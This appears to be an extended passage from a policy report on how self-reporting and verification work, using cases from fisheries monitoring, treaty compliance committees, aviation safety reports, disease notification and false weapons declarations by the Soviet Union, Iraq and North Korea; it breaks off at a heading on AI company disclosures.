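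The evidence came from Japan's own markets, but wholesalers had no reason to make their sales match a ship's logbook. Their role was similar to that of the Danish banks that report their customers' income. Trade records have also exposed over-fishing of Atlantic bluefin tuna. Catches exceeded quotas by 62% from 2005 to 2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Illegal Bluefin* (2012). That figure is probably too low because black-market sales leave no official record. The method would be much less useful for a cheap fish that people eat where it is landed.

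### Tracking ships from space

Auction data could not show where the tuna came from. Ship tracking can now often show where a catch came from, but not how large it was.

Many ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and direction through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) so that other ships can avoid them. Satellites pick up the signals, and analysts can often recognise fishing from the way a ship moves. In their 2018 paper *Tracking the global footprint of fisheries*, David Kroodsma and colleagues used AIS to follow more than 70,000 industrial fishing vessels and found them fishing in over 55% of the ocean.

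But AIS is itself a kind of self-report. *A Synergic Integration of AIS Data and SAR Imagery to Monitor Fisheries* classes it as a "cooperative" system because the information comes from the ship, and a crew can switch the transponder off or never install one.

Satellite radar can detect a ship without the crew's cooperation. The satellite sends out radio waves and records their reflections, which show ships against the water even at night and through cloud. The radar image does not identify the ship, so researchers compare it with the positions ships broadcast over AIS. If a ship broadcast its position at 10:00 and again at 10:20, software can estimate where it was when the satellite passed at 10:10. A radar detection close to that point is probably the same ship. A detection with no AIS position nearby comes from a ship that was not broadcasting, which researchers often call "dark".

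*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo and colleagues, 2024) compared 23.1 million satellite detections from 2017 to 2021 with public tracking data, using software to distinguish fishing vessels from other ships. It found that 72–76% of industrial fishing did not appear in public tracking systems, compared with 21–30% of other vessel activity. Much of the untracked fishing was around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. The images covered about 15% of the ocean, but that area contains over three-quarters of industrial activity, according to ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers.

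Ships that have transponders sometimes turn them off. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, estimated that deliberate disabling hid up to 6% of fishing vessels' activity, or more than 4.9 million hours. Disabling was common just outside the waters of Argentina and West African countries. The 6% covers only vessels that normally broadcast, so it is consistent with the much larger share in the radar study. Together they suggest that vessels that never broadcast account for more of the unseen activity than those that go silent for a while.

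### What a missing signal means

A missing signal may have an innocent explanation. ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* notes that the law does not require every boat to broadcast. Some boats report their position to their government through a separate, non-public system. Reception can fail, and crews turn transponders off to hide from pirates or to keep a good fishing ground secret from competitors.

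Still, ships that fish illegally often do not broadcast AIS. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* notes that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on an international list of illegal fishing vessels broadcast it in 2020 and 2021. How much an inspector can infer from a missing broadcast depends on how many ships fishing legally also do not broadcast. Suppose that 50 ships in a fleet of 1,000 fish illegally and that 40 of them do not broadcast. If broadcasting is optional, 40% of the ships fishing legally might not broadcast either. If the law requires it, perhaps only 2% do not, because of equipment faults.

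| | Broadcasting optional | Broadcasting required |
|---|---|---|
| Silent ships fishing illegally | 40 | 40 |
| Silent ships fishing legally | 380 | 19 |
| Share of silent ships that are illegal | 10% | 68% |

A government can therefore make silence far more informative by requiring all ships to broadcast. It could then inspect all 59 silent ships instead of 420, and penalise them for being silent without having to prove illegal fishing. However, the rule would catch only ships that stop broadcasting. The other ten illegal ships in the example keep their transponders on, and a licensed ship that broadcasts throughout its voyage can still report only half of its catch. Similarly, satellite images could reveal an undeclared data centre but would not show what its computers are doing.

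### Whether monitoring changes behaviour

Researchers have learned a great deal from tracking, but there is less evidence that it makes fishers behave better. Marine protected areas offer one test. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, a 2025 study by Jennifer Raynor and colleagues that combined AIS and radar, found about one-ninth as many fishing vessels per square kilometre in those areas as in unprotected national waters. Another 2025 study, *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* by Raphael Seguin and colleagues, found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of the coastal protected areas it examined. About two-thirds of those vessels were missing from public tracking.

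These findings are compatible, because many protected areas allow industrial fishing and Raynor and colleagues studied only those that ban it. Their result suggests that ships mostly obey strict bans, but it does not show that satellites are the reason. Governments may have chosen areas where few ships wanted to fish, and some governments also send patrols.

Cheaper local equipment could help separate these explanations. Cope, Tougher and colleagues (2022) used ordinary marine radar to monitor five protected areas off California for a year, as described in *Coastal radar as a tool for continuous and fine-scale monitoring*. A radar on shore can follow boats continuously, whereas a satellite detects them only when it passes over. If a government installed radars in some areas before others and told fishers, it could measure how much the monitoring itself deterred them.

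Some crews respond to being visible by turning off their transponders close to a country's waters. In the tuna case, as with Soviet whaling, early evidence of cheating brought little response. After the 1996 flight, Japan added some regulations, but the commission took no substantive steps to verify catches, and the market data suggest that large unreported catches continued for years. In 2006 the evidence was harder to dispute, and Japan lost half its quota. Its fleet reported catching 3,693 tonnes that year, well below its earlier limit. The real catch may not have fallen with the reported one, so the commission repeated the market calculation for 2006 to 2008 (CCSBT, 2009).

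Port inspections could connect the two kinds of evidence. Inspectors cannot search every ship thoroughly, but they could start with those that stopped transmitting their positions near a national boundary or a place where ships transfer catches at sea. They could then weigh the fish, check the species and compare the results with the logbook. This is possible only if the ship comes into port and the port state is willing to search it.

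## Treaty procedures that do not punish admitted shortfalls

Many treaty bodies treat a state in breach as one that meant to comply and needs help. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about whether this leniency works.

### The case for leniency and the reply

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They described three more common causes of a breach:

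- The wording is unclear. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required certain radars to stand on the "periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguable, before building one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from it.
- The state lacks the means. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide has to regulate power companies and drivers, which takes laws, scientists, officials and money.
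- The social and economic changes that a treaty calls for take time.

Penalties do not solve any of these problems. Sanctions are also expensive and hard to organise, so governments rarely use them. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. They treat good faith as a working assumption because it directs attention to what treaty bodies can do.

"On Compliance", published in spring 1993, states in a footnote that members of the whaling convention had "complied fully" with their quotas, and that whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. A few months later, Yablokov revealed the illegal Soviet catches. Anyone who judges compliance from official figures will make the same mistake and count successful concealment as compliance.

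*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance was generally high, but compares it to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes after the board cuts its rehearsals. The board may conclude that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra has switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what they sign, and most treaties ask for little more than governments would have done anyway. The paper calls the size of the change a treaty requires its "depth".

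Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties need larger punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. Suppose a modest treaty is worth 4 a year to a state that could gain 10 by cheating once. The other parties can deter it by withdrawing cooperation for three years, so that it loses 12. A deeper treaty might be worth 8 a year but offer 40 for cheating, and the others would have to withdraw cooperation for at least five years. In Downs and colleagues' example, two rounds of retaliation are enough to support a 5% cut in tariffs, but even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

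They have some historical support. Under the naval limits the great powers agreed after the First World War, Japan and Italy built cruisers 20% heavier than they had announced. Rival navies could count ships more easily than they could judge their weight, and the United States missed most of the Japanese violations. Domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about.

People who prefer help to penalties often cite oil tankers as an example. For more than twenty years, limits on how much oil a tanker could discharge had little effect. From 1978 a new agreement required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners complied. Downs and colleagues point out that port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost the owner about $20,000 a day. The equipment was also much easier to check than a discharge at sea, so the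 case supports better detection as much as tougher penalties.

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. This may only reflect that governments that care most about a problem write treaties that are both deeper and more strictly enforced. Some deep agreements had no enforcement provisions, including the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. Downs and colleagues doubt that such cases are typical, because the Soviet political system disappeared soon afterwards.

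The two sides disagree less about concealment than about shortfalls in general. Chayes and Chayes also thought that a high chance of discovery would deter a deliberate violator, even without sanctions. Under the earlier formula for honest reporting, however, a state that would lose something if its shortfall were exposed, and faces no penalty for hiding it, will report only if detection is certain.

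### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol was the first major environmental treaty to put a non-compliance procedure into practice. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, another state can complain, with supporting evidence, or the secretariat can raise a possible breach that it notices while preparing its reports. A state can also report itself, in four steps:

1. The state writes to the secretariat that it cannot fully comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts", and explains why.
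2. The secretariat passes the letter to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten states elected for two years.
3. The committee discusses the case with the state and looks for an "amicable solution". It can gather information inside the country only if the state invites it.
4. The committee sends its recommendations, which the state has no part in drafting, to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do.

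A state that deliberately broke the rules could not truthfully write the letter in the first step, so the procedure is designed for governments that tried to comply but failed.

Nobody used the formal route until 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine reported that they were about to miss their deadlines. All of them except Bulgaria had already raised the problem with the committee informally, according to Victor (1996) in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine had a good reason to come forward because they needed costly projects to comply, and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, would pay only if the committee approved each country's plan. The committee then reviewed their progress regularly.

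The parties also restricted where Russia could sell ozone-depleting substances, over Russia's objections. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late, after the World Bank and donor governments paid its producers to close. In the earlier model, the loss from confessing, r, was probably below zero for these countries, because admitting the shortfall brought them money they could not have got by staying silent.

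Money also helped with missing reports. In 1993 the committee invited nine states to explain their persistent failure to send baseline data. Six came, and five states supplied the figures at the meeting or shortly before it. For developing countries, grants to collect the data mattered more than the committee's questions. In 1994 the parties decided to cut off funding from states that still did not report, and the threat worked on Mauritania almost immediately. Victor concluded that the cooperative approach worked better because it was backed by the threat of penalties. He also warned against using such threats too often, since developing countries had joined largely for the funding and to avoid trade sanctions against non-members, and might leave if the money stopped.

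Reporting has since improved. In 1995, about half of the parties had not sent their data for 1993. By the committee's 2025 meeting, 185 parties had reported their data for 2024 and 13 had not, according to the Ozone Secretariat. But Victor found that the committee paid little attention to whether the data were accurate, and air measurements, not this procedure, exposed the illegal CFC-11.

States still report themselves, though apparently not often. The Ozone Secretariat's *List of implementation committee recommendations* is numbered up to 1,083 but gives no total for self-reports. At its second meeting of 2025, the committee dealt with six states that had exceeded their limits or otherwise breached the treaty, and the list describes only Israel as having reported itself. Israel had consumed well over its 2024 limit for HCFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs in many products. The committee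 asked for a plan by the end of March 2026 and imposed no penalty. With the five from 1995, that makes six cases, but there may well have been others in between.

A state can also reveal its own breach through routine data reports. North Korea reported producing 24.81 tonnes of HCFCs in 2021, weighted by ozone damage, when it had promised to produce no more than 24.80. It could easily have hidden the excess by changing the last digit. After North Korea also reported breaches for 2023 and 2024, the committee reminded it that the parties could consider stopping its supply of these gases. The threat may encourage compliance, but it also gives North Korea a reason to underreport next time.

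### The Paris committee

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has far less leverage. It must open a case when a state fails to submit a climate target or a required report, or fails to take part in the question stage. But it needs the state's consent to examine "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a report, so a government that submits a false inventory can refuse the examination.

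UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes the committee as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee opened 208 cases in 2025, most of them because states had not submitted new targets. Some parties must have had more than one case, since the Agreement has fewer than 200 parties. The committee sent letters and reminders, allowed extra time for replies and offered consultations.

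| Submitted after the committee opened its cases | October 2025 to March 2026 | March to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New climate targets | 75 | 10 |
| Required transparency reports | 13 | 1 |
| Reports from least developed countries and small island states | 9 | 2 |

By July 2026, 45 parties still had not submitted their new targets, and 14 had not sent everything the reporting rules required. It is hard to tell how much the letters helped, because many governments were probably just late and a UN climate summit in November 2025 gave them another reason to announce a target. The least developed countries and small island states had not missed a deadline, so the committee could not press them about one, yet they sent nearly as many reports as the states that had missed one.

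In July the committee also finished a guide to the help available for preparing targets and reports, in response to the difficulties states had described. The guide should be useful to a ministry with too few trained staff, but it will make no difference to a government that has the figures and prefers not to publish them.

An earlier climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, was tougher. *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* places its procedure among the "classical" ones and the Paris committee among the new. Kyoto's enforcement branch could suspend a state's right to trade emissions. It did so to Greece in 2008 over flaws in the country's inventory system, though Greece regained the right within months. But Canada, far above its emissions target, withdrew from the protocol before anyone could penalise it. A penalty can deter a state only if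 leaving the treaty would be worse for the state than the penalty.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has a system that protects people who admit mistakes without protecting everyone who breaks the rules. In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn everyone else.

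The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report, and return the part of the form with the pilot's name to the pilot as proof of filing.

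If a pilot reports a violation to NASA within ten days and the FAA learns of it from another source, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. It also excludes pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports. They are good for finding hazards but cannot show how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many pilots stay silent.

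Pilots want the waiver partly because an air traffic controller or radar record might reveal their mistake anyway, so the system depends on independent detection as well as trust in NASA. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate acts, so the system offers nothing to a pilot who intended to break the rules.

States could give their reports to a similarly neutral body, but removing the names would defeat the purpose of most treaties. Pilots can use a warning about a confusing runway without knowing who reported it, but a report that somebody has exceeded an arms limit is of little use to neighbours who do not know which country it was.

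### Reporting on torture

Self-reporting might also improve a government's conduct. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) tested this on the Convention Against Torture, whose members must report within a year of joining and every four years after that. A committee of independent experts questions officials about each report and publishes recommendations.

Creamer and Simmons followed 154 states from 1988 to 2014. For each year, they recorded whether the committee had reviewed the state and compared this with the state's human rights protection score two years later. The score covers killings and disappearances as well as torture, and relies largely on outside accounts, so a government cannot raise it just by writing a flattering report.

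Simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed states would be misleading because richer or more democratic states may both report more and torture less. Creamer and Simmons therefore estimated each state's chance of being reviewed in a given year, based on its wealth, institutions, past conduct and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to states that were reviewed when a review was unlikely, or not reviewed when one was likely. In a simplified version, if states of one type have a 20% chance of review, each one that is reviewed counts five times and each one that is not counts 1.25 times. This gives the reviewed and unreviewed groups a similar mix of states.

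A single review made little difference. An additional review in a state's history was associated with a score 0.235 standard deviations higher, slightly less than Argentina's improvement in 2004–05, when a new president purged the military and police leadership. The method cannot correct for unmeasured causes, such as a government's private wish to reform. Creamer and Simmons calculated that the result would remain statistically significant at the usual level if such causes explained up to about 0.1 of the difference. The evidence is therefore suggestive, but moderate hidden bias could weaken it.

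The reports were often poor. Autocracies sent them about as readily as other states but tended to whitewash their records. New democracies reported less often but more frankly. At the end of 2017, 25 of 162 members had not sent their first report, and Somalia's was 26 years overdue.

Creamer and Simmons think the process can help even when the state's report is evasive, because it gives other people a chance to respond. For each state report, the committee typically received more than five "shadow reports" from campaign groups and other organisations. In Latin America, they looked for signs that newspapers and legislators had also taken up the committee's findings. They expect the process to have less effect in stable autocracies, where people who speak out risk repression.

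This mechanism depends on victims, lawyers and journalists who know about the abuse and can talk about it. But the staff of a secret laboratory may face prison for contradicting the official report.

### When other countries supply the penalty

A treaty body's leniency does less to encourage governments to report disease outbreaks, because other countries may still restrict travel and trade. The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the subject, impose no penalty on a government that reports an outbreak, but other governments may close their borders to its travellers or refuse its exports. In the earlier model, the lack of a treaty penalty makes r zero, but the exposure cost, d, may still be large.

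SARS, a severe respiratory disease, began spreading in southern China in November 2002. The regulations then in force required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report SARS. China first gave the World Health Organization (WHO) figures in February 2003, after rumours had reached foreign doctors online. In early April the health minister said that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that one hospital in the city had 60. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's total from 37 confirmed cases to 339 and dismissed the minister and the city's mayor.

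China probably kept silent about SARS partly because it feared economic damage, and partly because of official secrecy and a wish for calm during a change of national leadership. Concealment did not prevent the damage, as WHO advised travellers to avoid Guangdong province and, later, Beijing. By then the disease had spread to many countries, and it eventually killed almost 800 people.

Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005. A state must now notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency, whatever the disease. WHO may also use unofficial sources, such as news reports, doctors' networks and laboratories. It then asks the government to verify the information and give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states. In exceptional cases it can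 keep its source confidential, which would protect someone in Jiang's position.

These rules make silence less attractive by making detection more likely, but WHO still depends on the government for details. WHO learned of the first COVID-19 cases from a notice on a Chinese city's website on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

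In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and South Africa announced it on 25 November, within days of the first sequences. Britain immediately suspended flights from six countries in the region, and the United States and many others soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's government complained that the restrictions amounted to punishing it for being good at detecting variants. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement.

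The restrictions may have given other countries some time to prepare, but they fell on the countries that had looked hardest for new variants. A government could avoid the same treatment by sequencing less, just as it can avoid reporting emissions by never collecting the data. It is hard to know whether any government has done so, because variants that nobody looks for go unreported. South Africa reported its variant partly because its scientists were used to sharing results quickly. Silence would also have gained it days at most, since the variant spread so fast that laboratories in other countries would soon have found it.

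The regulations do limit how other governments may respond. A state that goes beyond WHO's advice and significantly disrupts travel or trade must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and its measures should be no more restrictive than necessary. WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot overrule it. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a committee to help states carry out the regulations. This committee is also non-punitive. Governments therefore have little to fear from the treaty, whether they report an outbreak or close their borders to a country that reports one.

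## Declarations by states with secret weapons programmes

From 1987 the Soviet Union sent other governments an annual report on its biological laboratories. It was running the world's largest biological weapons programme at the time but left it out of the reports. Iraq and North Korea made false statements about their nuclear work in the early 1990s. In all three cases, outsiders later learned enough to compare what the government had declared with what it had been doing.

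### The annual exchange on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members made a political commitment, not a legal one, to exchange information every year on four topics: high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, the publication of research, and contacts between scientists. In 1991 they expanded the list to eight (United Nations, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). The new topics were biological defence programmes, national laws, vaccine factories, and any past weapons or defence programme since 1946.

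Soviet leaders decided to build a new weapons programme based on genetic engineering at about the time they signed the ban, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1973. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Biological Weapons* estimates that the whole programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak.

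The early forms made it easy to leave out a programme of this size. States had to name certain laboratories and describe their work, but an institute that studies plague may be developing a vaccine, a weapon or both. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A government could therefore give a laboratory's true name, address and size and lie only about its purpose.

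In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials lied about the cause, blaming contaminated meat, and Soviet delegates repeated this explanation at the 1986 conference that created the information exchange. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. After the Soviet collapse, American and Russian scientists mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

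### Defectors and the first visits

British and American intelligence agencies had collected a good deal of evidence by the mid-1980s, but their governments did little with it until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who took part in the visits to Soviet sites, describes what followed in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

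Under British and American pressure, President Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to let a joint team see four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The three governments first negotiated which sites the team would see and for how long, which gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

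In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites, three of which had contributed to the weapons programme that the United States ended in 1969. The team saw derelict filling lines and storage bunkers and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

### The disputed declaration of 1992

In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the country's biological weapons programme and publicly admitted that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia then had to fill in the new form on past programmes. On it, Russia acknowledged offensive work from 1946 until March 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect.

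Britain and the United States considered Russia's account badly incomplete. In September 1992 Russia agreed to clarify it in a joint statement usually called the Trilateral Agreement. The statement also allowed each side to visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, and said that working groups would arrange exchanges of scientists and of information on past weapons programmes.

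Russia first invited British and American officials to observe its own inquiry into Pasechnik's institute. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on.

British and American teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. They were entitled to only four, so the definition of a site mattered. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and Russia would open those only if the visitors gave up another site. Even so, at three of the four the teams found evidence of activity since 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for weapons-filling lines.

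On the return visits, Russia asked to see two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and let the visitors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed Pfizer's interests, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. The exposure cost, d, fell here on a company with no weapons to hide, much as Coe and Vaynman's account of inspections would predict.

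The process stalled mainly over military laboratories, which Russia refused to open. In 1994 Britain and the United States gave Russia confidential accounts of their former weapons programmes. Russia offered nothing in return at first, and its presentation that October fell well short of what the others expected. The parties also disagreed about how long visits should last and whether they could include sites in other countries. British and American leaders did not want to press a fragile Russian government too hard.

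Russia has since withdrawn part of the admission. Zilinskas writes that senior officials under President Vladimir Putin have described the Soviet programme as purely defensive, which he calls a lie. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that Russia also says it has no biological weapons stockpile and does no illegal work. Outsiders cannot check this because the military institutes remain closed. Whaling historians could read the fleets' own reports, but the documents on the Soviet weapons programme are still secret, so most of what is known comes from former Biopreparat staff, who did not have access to decisions at the top.

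### Who reports and who reads the reports

Participation in the exchange has grown. A record 113 states sent a report in 2024, and by 12 September 2025, 108 of the treaty's 189 members (57%) had sent one for the following round. States can restrict a report to other members or make it public. The head of the treaty's support unit told a meeting in August 2025 that 65% of that year's reports were restricted and 35% were public, according to the transcript in United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

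Even members with full access make little use of the reports. In late 2024, the unit surveyed about 60 national officials responsible for the treaty. Only 7% regularly read other countries' reports, while 59% rarely or never looked at them. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also complain of a lack of analysis and doubt that the reports are complete and accurate.

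Some officials told the unit that they had no legal authority to demand information from other parts of their government. A defence ministry with a secret laboratory can therefore choose not to mention it.

The support unit's head described the reports as "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated over inspections in the 1990s, but those talks collapsed in 2001. A working group has been trying again since 2023. It had formally agreed on about 91% of a draft report by mid-August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), though Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

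### Iraq and the missing half of verification

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared but still missed its secret weapons programme.

The checks worked like a stock count. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. Inspectors weigh and measure what is there, and a shortfall suggests that somebody has diverted material. But if the state keeps another 50 kilograms in a building it has never declared, the plant's accounts still balance. Inspectors can therefore use this method to establish that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete.

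At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, inspectors visited the declared buildings while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for weapons in others nearby. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything and accept much more intrusive inspections. Iraq's first declarations, in April, left out the enrichment programme. In June, after a defector described it, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July.

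The IAEA's governing board responded in 1992 by affirming that the agency could demand "special inspections" at undeclared places. In 1995 the board stated that safeguards should verify that declarations are both correct and complete.

### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea was the first big test of the new approach. In May 1992 its government declared that, in a single operation in 1990, it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

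Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory at Yongbyon and took samples of plutonium and waste. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemists remove the americium when they separate the plutonium, so its later build-up shows how long ago they did so. After t years,

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after separation, 10% after two years and 16% after three. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but they would all have given the same date if North Korea had told the truth. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the declared plutonium, so there had to be more plutonium than North Korea had declared.

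The samples could not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997 to make undeclared work harder to hide. A state that adopts it accepts several new obligations:

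- It reports on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material.
- It describes every building on a nuclear site, including those without nuclear material.
- It reports its manufacture and export of specialised nuclear equipment, which inspectors can compare with importers' records.
- It gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they are already on the site.
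- It lets inspectors take environmental samples at places beyond those where it has declared nuclear material.

The Additional Protocol addresses the weakness that Iraq exploited at Tuwaitha, but it is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021. The protocol lets states use "managed access" to protect commercial and military secrets, for example by covering equipment. Inspectors still need some idea of where to look in a large country, and another government's spies may have the best information.

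### Evidence that states keep to themselves

Governments often know about a violation and say nothing. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but kept the information secret. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, explain such silence as a trade-off. Exposing a rival can pressure it to comply, but can also reveal how the accuser got the information. The rival may then change its codes, move its equipment underground or arrest an informant.

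During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles. This won it support at home and abroad, but the director of the CIA complained the following year that the disclosures had damaged the agency's ability to collect intelligence.

If a government publishes its conclusion but withholds the details, other countries may have no way to judge the claim. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can help if it can keep secrets and has a reputation for neutrality. The government gives it the sensitive evidence in private. The organisation's experts compare that evidence with other information, and the organisation then publishes its findings without the details that would expose the government's source.

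In a closed session in February 1993, the IAEA's board saw American satellite photographs of suspected waste sites in North Korea. The photographs supported what inspectors had already inferred from their own samples.

UN inspectors in Iraq used intelligence in a similar way to uncover its biological weapons programme. Iraq said after the war that it had done only defensive research. Israeli intelligence led the inspectors to records of foreign companies that had sold Iraq tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals needed only a fraction of a tonne a year. The inspectors could confront Iraq with the companies' sales records, so their case did not depend on trust in Israeli intelligence. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin.

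Secret evidence is much harder to trust when nobody can confirm it in this way. The accused state cannot answer evidence it has not seen, and other governments may suspect that the accuser is manipulating them, as they have had good reason to. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. It relied largely on an Iraqi defector who had made the story up and whom American officials had barely been able to question. Pasechnik was also a defector, but his information was good, and visitors could compare his account with what they saw at the institutes.

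Governments also choose which evidence to hand over. Carnegie and Carson expect them to inform on rivals and protect friends, so an organisation could be neutral and still investigate mostly the enemies of countries with large intelligence services. The organisation's secrecy is also imperfect. Carnegie and Carson report that leaks are rare, but they rely partly on interviews with practitioners, who have some reason to think well of their own systems. One practitioner conceded that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems.

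### What a false declaration leaves behind

A false declaration can still be useful, because it commits a government to claims that may later be disproved. In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples from Yongbyon showed that plutonium had been separated on three different dates, which was enough to show that the government had lied. Without the declaration, the samples would have shown only that North Korea had separated some plutonium. Iraq's denials also gave inspectors specific claims to check against trucks, documents or invoices.

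The Soviet returns on biology were less useful because they contained few claims specific enough to disprove. A visitor who found a plague laboratory where the government had declared medical research would not have shown the declaration to be false. If states had to report how much of each agent they grew, and the capacity of their fermenters and aerosol chambers, inspectors or defectors could contradict them more easily. But these details would also reveal more about legitimate defence work and drug companies' methods, and without inspections a government could invent the figures.

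Proving that a government lied about a weapons programme does not force it to end the programme. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Russia faced few consequences for its inadequate 1992 declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention. But Russian officials who now call the Soviet programme defensive contradict that declaration, which any member state can still read in the convention's database.

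## What AI companies have disclosed about themselves

No treaty yet requires governments to declare their AI work, so the only sizeable body of AI self-reports comes from companies. Companies aren't equivalent to states, but they also have rivals, secrets and reasons to play down bad news.

### What companies have to report

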